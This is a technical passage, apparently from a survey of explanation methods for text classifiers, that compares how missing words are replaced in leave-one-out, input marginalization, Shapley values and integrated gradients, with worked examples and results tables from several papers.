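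The placeholders keep every other word in position, but they add a token. Researchers often describe swapping in [PAD] as replacing the word with zero, because [PAD] is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary. Normally an attention mask makes the model ignore padding, but without that mask, a [PAD] in the middle of a sentence affects the other tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which explains models that read both images and text, changes the mask instead, leaving the word's embedding as it is but stopping the rest of the model from reading it. The paper argues that any replacement adds its own signal, while masking excludes the token. Masking requires access to the model's internals, and the remaining tokens' position vectors still reveal a gap.

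BERT rarely encounters [UNK] because it splits rare words into pieces, and it learned to classify from texts that don't contain [MASK]. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses a [MASK] token with large language models, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and asserts that this introduces no off-distribution artifacts. This claim needs testing, since few large language models are trained on [MASK].

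### Averaging over words that fit

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A sentiment classifier gives this sentence a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the probability to 0.890. The paper attributes the drop to the [PAD] token, because a comma carries hardly any sentiment and neural networks tend to be less confident about off-distribution inputs.

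Their remedy, input marginalization, replaces the token with every word that could plausibly stand there and averages the results:

p(class without token i) = sum over w of P(w | the other tokens) × p(class | the text with w in place of token i)

The calculation for one token takes four steps:

1. Put [MASK] in the token's position and run BERT's masked language model, which gives a probability P for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
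2. Put each candidate w into the sentence and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by P.
4. Compare the average with the original output on a log-odds scale.

The score is

score of token i = log₂ odds(p(class | x)) − log₂ odds(p(class without token i))

where odds(p) = p/(1 − p). On this scale, the drop from 0.979 to 0.890 gives the comma a score of about 2.5.

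With input marginalization, the candidates to replace the comma include "a" (likelihood 0.009, output 0.977) and "not" (likelihood 0.002, output 0.457). "Not" changes the output a lot, but because each output is weighted by its likelihood, it lowers the average by only about 0.001.

Input marginalization also changes what a score means. In a negative review that calls something a "bit" disappointing, it gives "bit" a negative score for the negative class, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. Replacing "bit" with [PAD] did not show this effect.

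Running the classifier on all 30,522 candidates for each token would take far too long. Keeping only candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001 leaves 791 per token on average, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with the full calculation. Raising the threshold to 0.001 leaves 33, with a correlation of 0.993. A 20-token review still takes about 660 runs at that threshold, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

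Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 700 film-review sentences with a version of the deletion test. They replaced the highest-scored tokens one after another with words drawn from BERT, stopping at 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output, which is smaller when the output falls faster. Input marginalization had an area of 0.497, compared with 0.528 for [PAD] and 0.517 for [UNK].

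They also used the dataset's sentiment labels for single words. Words labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with [PAD]. The lower average mainly shows that the scores from input marginalization are plausible. It doesn't show that they are faithful, because a badly trained classifier may well rely on neutral words, and a faithful explanation would then give those words high scores.

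The scores depend on the language model as well as the classifier. With the standard BERT supplying the candidates, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in two places where neither word should carry much sentiment. After two more rounds of training BERT's language model on film reviews, with the classifier unchanged, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. Presumably the retrained model had learned that words like "film" are likely in a film review. Treating all 30,522 tokens as equally likely did not give a sensible explanation.

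Harbecke and Alt proposed almost the same method in the same year, using the difference in probability instead of log-odds. One of their examples shows a side effect of replacing words. A RoBERTa classifier labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and deleting "forced" has little effect because "condescending" is still there. But when BERT drew 100 replacements for "forced", it produced "warm" four times and "beautiful" twice, and either word cut the probability of "negative" to below 0.001. "Forced" therefore gets a high score, which partly reflects how strongly the classifier responds to "warm" and "beautiful", neither of which is in the review.

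Over whole datasets, the new scores had an average correlation with deletion scores of only 0.52 on film reviews, 0.60 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure makes sense because deletion often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while BERT's candidates usually don't. The correlations were slightly lower with [UNK] instead of deletion.

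### The case against input marginalization

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) argue that the test favored the method because both use BERT to replace words. They repeated the experiment and included leave-one-out with plain deletion, a scoring method missing from the original comparison. They ran two versions of the test, one deleting the top-scored words and the other replacing each with BERT's most likely word. The table gives the area under the curve for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related. Lower values are better.

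| Scoring method | Reviews, test deletes | Reviews, test uses BERT | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test uses BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out, [PAD] | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Leave-one-out, [UNK] | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization does best of the four methods whenever the test uses BERT and worst whenever the test deletes words. Plain deletion does best in both tests that delete words. So we can't use either version of the test to determine which scores are more faithful.

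They then removed the top-scored 10% of words from every review, trained a new classifier on what was left and measured its accuracy, which should fall furthest if the scores found the most informative words. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with scores from plain deletion, to 76.2% with input marginalization and to 89.2% when they removed random words. The gap between plain deletion and input marginalization was statistically significant here but not in the other five cases they tried, so the results are best read as a tie. Plain deletion also agreed better overall with words that human annotators had highlighted, though this again tests plausibility.

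A more basic objection is that input marginalization can give almost no credit to words that are easy to predict. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and in the second they prepare cars for racing, so the correct label is "contradiction". BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963. Input marginalization gave all three words almost no credit, and still did when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer three times.

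The reason is visible in the formula. Let p be the likelihood of the original word, f the classifier's output on the original text, and g its average output over all the other candidates. In terms of probability, the word's score is

f − [p × f + (1 − p) × g] = (1 − p) × (f − g)

Since f and g lie between 0 and 1, the score can't exceed 1 − p, however much the classifier relies on the word. Across three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% to 65% of the time. The average likelihood in those cases was at least 0.81, and a word with a likelihood of 0.81 can score at most 0.19.

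This limit applies to differences in probability, but Kim and colleagues use log-odds. If the classifier's output is 0.999, a word with a likelihood of 0.81 could still reach a log-odds score of 7.9, while "hot", with a likelihood of 0.9997, could reach only about 0.4. So the objection is strongest for words that are nearly certain.

Whether "hot" should get near-zero credit depends on what the explanation is for. The word adds almost no information to the sentence, because a reader who sees "air balloons for takeoff" can guess that "hot" comes first. But the classifier might still be using "hot", and someone debugging it would want to know that. Input marginalization doesn't separate a word's effect on the classifier from how predictable the word is in English.

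Deleting a word also did less damage than the comma example suggests, so a replacement had less to fix. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, and replacing it using BERT lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.9 points. These are averages, so deleting a word can still make a classifier behave oddly on a particular sentence.

### Three value functions for Shapley values

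For Shapley values, the stand-in may have to fill one gap, half the text or all of it. There are three standard ways to define the value function v(S):

- The single-baseline version fills every gap from one fixed text, such as a row of [PAD] tokens. This gives v(S) = f(tokens in S, baseline elsewhere).
- The random-background version fills the gaps with the words that another text has in those positions, and averages the output over many such texts.
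- The conditional version averages the output only over texts that already contain the tokens in S. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S].

The second version is also called marginal or interventional, and the third observational. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions' value functions agree only if the features are mutually independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

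Suppose half of all reviews contain both "thumbs" and "up" and the other half contain neither. A classifier gives a score of 1 if "thumbs" is present and 0 otherwise, so "up" has no effect on the score. We want to explain the score of 1 for a review with both words, using a review with neither as the single baseline.

| Value function | Shapley: "thumbs" | Shapley: "up" | Leave-one-out: "thumbs" | Leave-one-out: "up" |
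|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random background | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With a random background, the classifier's average score is 0.5 when both words are absent and stays at 0.5 when only "up" is present. The conditional version averages over only the reviews that contain "up". All of them also contain "thumbs", so the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. Either word alone produces this gain of 0.5, and adding the other changes nothing, so each word gets 0.25.

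The last two columns show how this relates to the dispute over input marginalization, which is leave-one-out with a conditional value function estimated by a language model. In the conditional row, "thumbs" scores zero because "up" makes it perfectly predictable, even though "thumbs" is the only word the classifier uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar example with numbers. A model outputs y² and doesn't use x, but x equals 5 only when y does. For the input (5, 5), the output is 22.5 above average, and the conditional version splits this equally between x and y, giving each 11.25. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it ignores.

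### Is it wrong to credit a feature the model never reads?

The main argument for the conditional version is that it evaluates the model only on inputs that could occur. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, add that earlier researchers consider it the only version consistent with the axioms of probability. They also describe random backgrounds as biased when features depend on each other, which is true if the aim is to estimate conditional Shapley values but is not a reason to choose that aim.

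Crediting features the model doesn't use can also be an advantage. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it some credit because it is related to features the model does use. If the omitted feature were race, the same effect could reveal that the model was relying on a proxy for it. Kumar and colleagues explain that researchers who study such indirect influence count this as a merit.

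Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, and they tried an example of each. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. Setting a borrower's top-ranked features to average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from random backgrounds, because the conditional version gave credit to features the model doesn't use. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40, because a sparse model used only some genes from groups of related ones. Training a model that spreads its weights over related genes also improved the ranking, without changing the value function.

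Rozenfeld (2024) argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the conditional approach is unsound from a causal point of view and that the marginal one is preferable in general, not just for some applications.

Someone who asks why a classifier flagged a comment is usually asking about the classifier itself, which is a reason to replace missing words using a fixed baseline or a random background. But both methods test the classifier on word combinations that nobody would write. This problem is worse for text than for tables, because mixing two sentences usually produces nonsense, while mixing two rows in a table of loan applicants may produce only an unlikely borrower.

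The conditional version is also hard to compute. The obvious way is to average over training texts that share the words in S, but few texts share even four or five words in the same positions. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, all its features get equal Shapley values, no matter what the model does. This is because knowing any one feature identifies the input completely, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Text is less extreme because single words recur, but as S grows, the only text that matches it is soon the one being explained. Using a language model to fill the gaps avoids this problem but makes the scores depend on the language model.

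### Random and conditional backgrounds on text

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, compares random and conditional backgrounds on text. The opening example is the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. Both versions put "confusing" and "fun" at the extremes of the ranking, but they often misplaced "plot" and "but". (The reference ranking is not independent evidence. Lu asked language researchers for possible rankings and selected among them with the same kind of tests that the paper uses later.)

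One cause is that the replacement for a word can affect the output more than the word itself. To find the contribution of "plot" to the coalition "is fun but", the conditional version fills the remaining gaps with likely words:

| With "plot" | Probability of "negative" | With a replacement | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot is fun but brief | 0.035 | practice is fun but brief | 0.515 |
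| plot is fun but vague | 0.711 | script is fun but vague | 0.820 |

In these two samples, "plot" seems to lower the probability of "negative" by 0.48 and 0.11. Most of the 0.48 comes from the classifier's odd response to "practice". "Warm" had the same effect in the "forced, familiar" review. A larger sample would average out some of these accidents, but not a systematic tendency.

Lu's solution is to give less weight to replacements that point to a particular class. For a replacement word w, let H(w) be the entropy of the classes given w, divided by its maximum. H(w) is 1 if w gives no hint about the class and 0 if it settles the matter. Each sampled contribution then becomes

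f(text with token i) − H(w) × f(text with w in place of token i)

The weight applies only to the second term, so a token that makes no difference can still get a nonzero score. For example, if the output is 0.9 with either word and H(w) is 0.5, the token gets 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. The scores therefore violate the dummy axiom and no longer add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they are useful at most as a ranking.

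They did well as a ranking. The table shows comprehensiveness for the top 20% of words, averaged over five runs with 100 samples each. SNIPS contains short commands to a voice assistant, and 20 Newsgroups contains forum posts averaging 143 words.

| Background | Film reviews | SNIPS | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Random, reweighted | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
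| Conditional, reweighted | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

In the paper's main tests, random backgrounds beat conditional ones on film reviews, Yelp reviews and SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. Reweighted conditional backgrounds could beat plain random ones on SNIPS and 20 Newsgroups. Reweighted random backgrounds did best overall.

These tests replace words with [PAD], which is neither of the backgrounds being compared. Lu repeated the tests by deleting the words instead and found similar results, so the choice of [PAD] is less likely to have decided the outcome, but both versions still run the classifier on damaged text.

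Random backgrounds can also produce fluent sentences. For "most new movies have a bright sheen", one draw took the last three words from "a technical triumph and an extraordinary bore" and produced "most new movies have an extraordinary bore". A language model that Lu had trained further on the datasets produced "most new movies have gone the back". The extra training still improved the conditional results considerably, so part of their disadvantage came from the language model and not from the conditional approach.

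### Why the stand-in matters more for Shapley values

Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values also depend on the scores of texts with many words missing, including the empty text. The "not bad" classifier gave the empty text 0, "not" −0.2, "bad" −0.8 and "not bad" 0.6. Suppose another stand-in changes the empty text's score to 0.4 and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Score of the empty text | Shapley: "not" | Shapley: "bad" | Leave-one-out: "not" | Leave-one-out: "bad" |
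|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

If "not" comes first, it now lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 0.2, so its average over the two orders falls from 0.6 to 0.4. "Bad" had no apparent effect before and now counts against the class, even though the classifier responds to actual words exactly as it did.

In a text of n tokens, raising the empty text's score by d lowers every Shapley value by d/n. For a 20-token review, a change of 0.4 would lower each value by only 0.02 and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if the stand-in shifts the classifier's output by an amount that depends only on how many words are missing. By symmetry, every token's Shapley value then changes equally, and by completeness the changes add up to minus the shift at the empty text. The shifts for partly empty texts cancel, however large they are.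 The ranking can change only if the stand-in shifts the output by different amounts for fragments with the same number of words missing.

Real classifiers probably do that, and their behavior gets worse as more words disappear. Pham and colleagues compared their one-word deletions with the samples used by LIME, which on average lack half the words, about as many as the coalitions in a Shapley value:

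| Dataset | Accuracy lost, one word deleted | Accuracy lost, about half deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.5 points | 16.4 points |
| e-SNLI | 4.9 points | 25.7 points |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 1.1 points | 17.9 points |

Some of this loss is expected, since a text with half its words missing contains less evidence. The figures don't show how much of the loss comes from missing evidence and how much comes from the classifier handling incomplete text badly.

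Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure one form of confusion directly. They compare how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random features removed. If p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after removal, then

missingness bias = sum over c of q(c) × log(q(c)/p(c))

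The bias is zero if the share of texts assigned to each class stays the same when words are removed. If a classifier calls half of all complete reviews negative, but 80% of them negative once words are removed, the bias is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The measure counts any change in the shares as an error, which is too strict for some tasks. For example, a spam filter should find less spam once half the suspicious words are gone.

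Their experiments cover images, tables and text. For text, they gave medical exam questions to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with the string UNKWORDS. The severity of the bias was strongly related to the share of features removed. Simple changes to the stand-in, which for text meant deleting the words instead, had inconsistent results.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output instead of searching for a better stand-in. They replace the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are chosen so that the corrected output on an incomplete input matches the class predicted for the complete one. They recommend fitting a separate W and b for each fraction of missing words. The correction reduced the bias across all three kinds of data and often worked better than retraining the whole model. Because it depends only on the logits, it can undo a general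 drift towards one class but can't distinguish a text that lost an important word from one that merely became strange.

Realistic replacements should help most when many words are missing, and Pham and colleagues found some evidence for this. They changed LIME to replace words with BERT's most likely predictions instead of deleting them. In the retraining test, accuracy after removing the top 10% of words fell to 74.0% with the new version and 75.5% with ordinary LIME. After removing 30%, accuracy was 70.8% with the new version and 77.5% with ordinary LIME. The new version was no better at matching words that people had highlighted.

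This seems to conflict with Lu's finding that conditional backgrounds often do worse than random ones. But Pham and colleagues compared BERT's words with deletion, while Lu compared them with words from other texts. They also used different tests, one of which retrains the classifier. Both results could be right if deletion is a poor choice when half the words are missing.

Language models also become less reliable as the gaps grow. BERT was trained to fill in text with about 15% of the tokens hidden, but computing Shapley values involves completing texts with half or nearly all of them missing. Harbecke and Alt expected this difficulty when they suggested combining their method with SHAP. If only "but" is left from "plot is fun but confusing", almost any sentence would fit, so that coalition's value depends on which ones the language model happens to produce.

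## Where should the gradient path start, and what should it pass through?

Integrated gradients need a stand-in for missing words too, as the starting point of their path. A second problem with text is that nearly every later point on the path is a set of vectors that matches no sequence of words.

By completeness, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the starting point x′ fixes their total. The path affects only how that total is split among the words.

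The "great film" classifier shows how much the starting point matters. "Great" contributes 3 to its logit and "film" contributes 1. If every baseline token has the embedding b and contributes w·b, a word's score is its own contribution minus w·b, multiplied by the average slope of the sigmoid along the path.

| w·b | Output at the baseline | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0180 | 0.6025 | 0.3615 | 0.9640 |
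| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.3615 | 0.1205 | 0.4820 |
| 1 | 0.8808 | 0.1012 | 0 | 0.1012 |
| 2 | 0.9820 | 0.0177 | −0.0177 | 0 |

"Film" scores zero when w·b = 1, as in the earlier [UNK] example. With the same word and classifier, its score is negative when w·b = 2, because "film" then contributes less than the token it replaces.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with an output near zero, and they also describe a good baseline as one where the prediction is neutral. These requirements conflict for the probability in a two-class model, where a neutral output is 0.5. An output of 0.018 means the classifier is confident that the "empty" text is negative, and "film" then gets 0.3615 largely because it isn't a negative word. The two requirements agree if we explain the logit, which is zero when the classifier is undecided.

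"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also warns that a low model output isn't enough to make a baseline suitable. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can reduce a class's score to zero, and the attributions would then partly describe that change. The baseline should therefore contain no signal at all, which is harder to check than the model's output.

### Zero, padding or a mask

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they admitted that a row of zero vectors, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. Their argument is plausible for a network that learns its embeddings while learning to classify. But BERT learns its embeddings mainly by filling in blanks, so a word with a small embedding may still matter for sentiment.

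BERT also adds a position vector to each embedding and rescales the result to a standard size before the first layer. Without the position vector, half an embedding would be the same as a whole one after rescaling. Shrinking an embedding therefore doesn't fade a word the way dimming fades a picture.

[PAD] is at least a real token, but researchers disagree about whether training changes its embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, describes the embedding as untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. All three researchers prefer [MASK], which stood in for all kinds of words during training and so should not resemble any one of them.

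Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on texts consisting entirely of one token:

| Text | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They don't name the model, and the outputs can't be probabilities because some are above 1. If they are log-odds, 25 [MASK] tokens get a probability of 0.51 and 100 [PAD] tokens get 0.75, so [MASK] is much closer to neutral. If each number is the logit of one class, a value near zero doesn't show that the input is neutral, because softmax depends on the differences between logits. Either way, the output depends on length, so a token that is a good baseline for a 25-word review may be a poor one for a 10-word review.

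Aghababaei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about [MASK]. Their RoBERTa model rates agency on a scale from negative to positive, so zero really is neutral. They compared the zero vector, [MASK], [PAD] and the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. The zero vector gave the output closest to zero at almost every length. [MASK] had the worst comprehensiveness on all four of their datasets, by a small but statistically significant margin, although it had the smallest numerical error. They chose the zero vector. (Zero and [PAD] gave different outputs, so the two are not interchangeable in this model.)

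In Enguehard's tests, integrated gradients scored better on comprehensiveness when it started from [MASK] instead of [PAD]. The score rose in all nine combinations of three models (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). The smallest gain was from 0.201 to 0.307, for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, and the largest was from 0.186 to 0.534, for DistilBERT on IMDb.

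Enguehard also reports log-odds, the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after the test replaces the top 20% of words. This measure seems unsuitable for comparing baselines. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding involves no baseline, so its results should be the same in both sets of experiments. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same, but its log-odds changes from −0.806 to −0.438, presumably because the test replaced words with whichever token was serving as the baseline.

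In the planted-token experiment by Bastings and colleagues, where the right answer was known, [PAD] worked better than [MASK] as a baseline. No token is best in every case, even among models of the same type. Running the classifier on a text made only of the baseline token, at the same length as the real text, is useful because it shows what the scores will be measured against.

People usually keep some tokens unchanged in the baseline. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which explains models that take images and text as input, replaces the user's words with padding but keeps the prompt template and special tokens. The scores then measure the effect of the user's words, given the template.

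A well-chosen starting point doesn't make the rest of the path familiar to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that its path from [MASK] is well defined because the model has replaced tokens with [MASK] many times in training. But the model was trained only on [MASK] tokens and whole words, not on the vectors between them that the path passes through.

### A path that stays near real words

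*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, by Sanyal and Ren, argues that gradients at such in-between points can be misleading. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) similarly reports that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models, where the path leaves the range of familiar inputs. Sanyal and Ren's solution is to bend the path towards real words. They build it backwards, from each word to [PAD]:

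1. Find the word's nearest neighbors among the embeddings in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's number and the baseline's. Numbers already in that range stay as they are. Each of the others becomes the word's number moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline, where m is the number of steps.
4. Make the adjusted vector the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.
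5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point in each dimension, and add up the results.

For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, the word could be at (4, 2) and the baseline at (0, 0), with m = 10. If the anchor is (3, 5), the 3 stays because it lies between 0 and 4. The 5 is outside the range from 0 to 2, so it becomes 2 − 2/10 = 1.8. The next point is (3, 1.8).

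There are two ways to choose the anchor. "Greedy" takes the neighbor that the adjustment moves least, and "MaxCount" takes the one with the most numbers already in range. The adjusted points are still not words, but they are closer to them. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 on the straight line to 0.229 with Greedy.

Sanyal and Ren measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds for the top 20% of words. This table shows comprehensiveness for the straight line from [PAD], followed by Greedy:

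| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.248 → 0.310 | 0.182 → 0.319 | 0.208 → 0.257 |
| BERT | 0.237 → 0.292 | 0.107 → 0.221 | 0.203 → 0.267 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 → 0.218 | 0.226 → 0.198 | 0.149 → 0.148 |

Greedy clearly helped DistilBERT and BERT but not RoBERTa, although it improved sufficiency for RoBERTa on two of the three datasets. Human judges also preferred the discretized explanations, which is evidence of plausibility.

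Staying near real words may not explain the gains. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, log-odds on IMDb with DistilBERT improved from −0.446 to −0.834 (lower is better). Their best method reached −0.878, so random anchors gave about 90% of the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between log-odds and distance from real words averaged only 0.32, and was −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDb.

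No path can consist entirely of words. Sanyal and Ren adjust the anchors because they believe the calculation requires each number to move in one direction only. Enguehard points out that it doesn't, so a path could jump from one word to the next. But the jumps would be large, so the sum would approximate the integral badly. Adding points makes the sum more accurate, but the new points fall between words. When Sanyal and Ren repeatedly inserted midpoints into a path for DistilBERT on SST-2, the completeness error fell from 4.9% to 1.9%, while log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

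Sinha Roy and Kundu's uniform discretized path tries to keep the search from wandering. It first marks equally spaced points on the straight line, then looks for an anchor near each one and adjusts it as before. It starts from [MASK] instead of [PAD], so their experiments changed the starting point and the path together. Enguehard's results help separate the two effects. In this table of comprehensiveness, the last two columns come from Enguehard and the others from Sinha Roy and Kundu:

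| Model and dataset | Straight, [PAD] | Discretized, [PAD] | Uniform discretized, [MASK] | Straight, [MASK] | Discretized, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 | 0.445 | 0.384 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 0.534 | 0.304 |
| BERT, IMDb | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.302 | 0.207 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.341 | 0.273 |
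| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.307 | 0.293 |

The straight line from [MASK] does best in every row. Comparing numbers across papers is risky, especially for IMDb, where the samples of reviews differed. But Enguehard ran the straight and discretized paths side by side, and the straight line did better in all nine combinations when both started from [MASK], including the three with RoBERTa. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path probably came from a better starting point.

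The uniform path also improved results slightly on a question-answering task, where comprehensiveness for the start of the answer rose from 0.732 with the straight line to 0.742. Its scores are poor as shares of the output, though. On the film reviews, the median completeness error was between 15% and 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for the original discretized path. (Sanyal and Ren's figure of 4.9% for DistilBERT on SST-2 compares with 33% here, so the two papers may have measured the error differently.)

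### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, addresses a different problem with the straight line. All the words move together, so the classifier receives inputs in which every word is blended with the baseline, and their meaning may be quite unlike the original sentence's. For each word in turn, sequential integrated gradients replaces that word with [MASK] and moves only its embedding back to its real value, leaving the rest of the sentence intact.

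Write x̄ⁱ for the text with [MASK] in place of token i, and x̄ᵢⱼ for the j-th number in the embedding of [MASK]. The attribution of the j-th number in token i's embedding is

φᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Adding these up over j gives a familiar quantity. The proof of completeness for ordinary integrated gradients still applies, but all the other tokens are the same at both ends of the path and contribute nothing. Only token i's numbers are left, so

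sum over j of φᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the output with the word minus the output with [MASK] in its place, which is leave-one-out with [MASK] as the replacement.

Enguehard's paper presents the same equation as a form of completeness for each word. The printed sum runs over i, but Enguehard correctly describes it in the text as a sum over the features j. The method's last step divides all the words' scores by their norm, which doesn't change their order or ratios. Sequential integrated gradients therefore rank words exactly as leave-one-out does, apart from numerical error.

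We can check this on "great film", using a zero vector in place of [MASK]. Restoring "great" moves the logit from 1 to 4. The sigmoid's average slope over that range is 0.0837, so the score is 3 × 0.0837 = 0.251. Restoring "film" moves the logit from 3 to 4 and gives 0.0294. Both scores match the leave-one-out scores from before.

Leave-one-out needs far less computation than the sequential method. For a 25-word sentence, it runs the classifier 26 times, while the sequential method with 50 steps computes 1,250 gradients. If a gradient takes three times as much computation as a run, the sequential method needs about 140 times as much in total. Explaining 2,000 IMDb reviews took Enguehard about two days for DistilBERT, or 86 seconds per review. Bending the path towards real words wouldn't help either, because any smooth path from [MASK] to the word gives the same sum.

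The method has the same weakness with duplicated words as leave-one-out. In "great, superb", each word gets only 0.1, as long as [MASK] adds nothing to the score. The identity also implies that two identical words get equal scores if swapping the inputs never changes the output, because masking either word then gives the same output. This removes one of the reservations in Enguehard's paper, which states that the scores can be unequal even in this case.

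Here is the comprehensiveness Enguehard found for the sequential method, starting from [PAD] and then from [MASK]:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.466, 0.473 | 0.585, 0.564 | 0.378, 0.331 |
| BERT | 0.393, 0.392 | 0.352, 0.364 | 0.360, 0.390 |
| RoBERTa | 0.398, 0.440 | 0.291, 0.404 | 0.318, 0.361 |

It beat the straight line in all nine combinations with [PAD] and in seven with [MASK]. Enguehard concludes that keeping the rest of the sentence intact matters. That may be true, but the method is also a form of erasure, which comprehensiveness favors. The comparison did not include leave-one-out, which would have made this connection obvious.

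The identity also helps explain why the choice of token usually matters less here. A sentence with one [PAD] in it keeps its other words, while ordinary integrated gradients start from a text of only [PAD] tokens.

Aghababaei and colleagues found no such advantage for their agency model. They used a zero vector in place of [MASK]. The sequential method beat the straight line only in comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens. The sequential method took 4.66 seconds for a short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

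### Averaging over many starting points

With any single baseline, integrated gradients misses features that match it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with an image of a killer whale, whose black parts score zero from a black baseline even though they belong to the animal. "Film" scored zero at w·b = 1 for much the same reason.

Expected gradients reduce the problem by averaging over many baselines:

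φᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each sample draws a baseline x′, often another training example, and a random position α between 0 and 1 on the path from x′ to x, then computes one gradient at that point. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, as Shapley values do with a random background.

Suppose half the baselines for "great film" have w·b = 0 and half have w·b = 2. "Great" then gets 0.1896 and "film" gets 0.0514, the averages of their scores in the first table. They add up to 0.2410, which is the output for "great film", 0.9820, minus the average baseline output, 0.7410. "Film" now has a small positive score, but it is the average of a positive score and a negative one.

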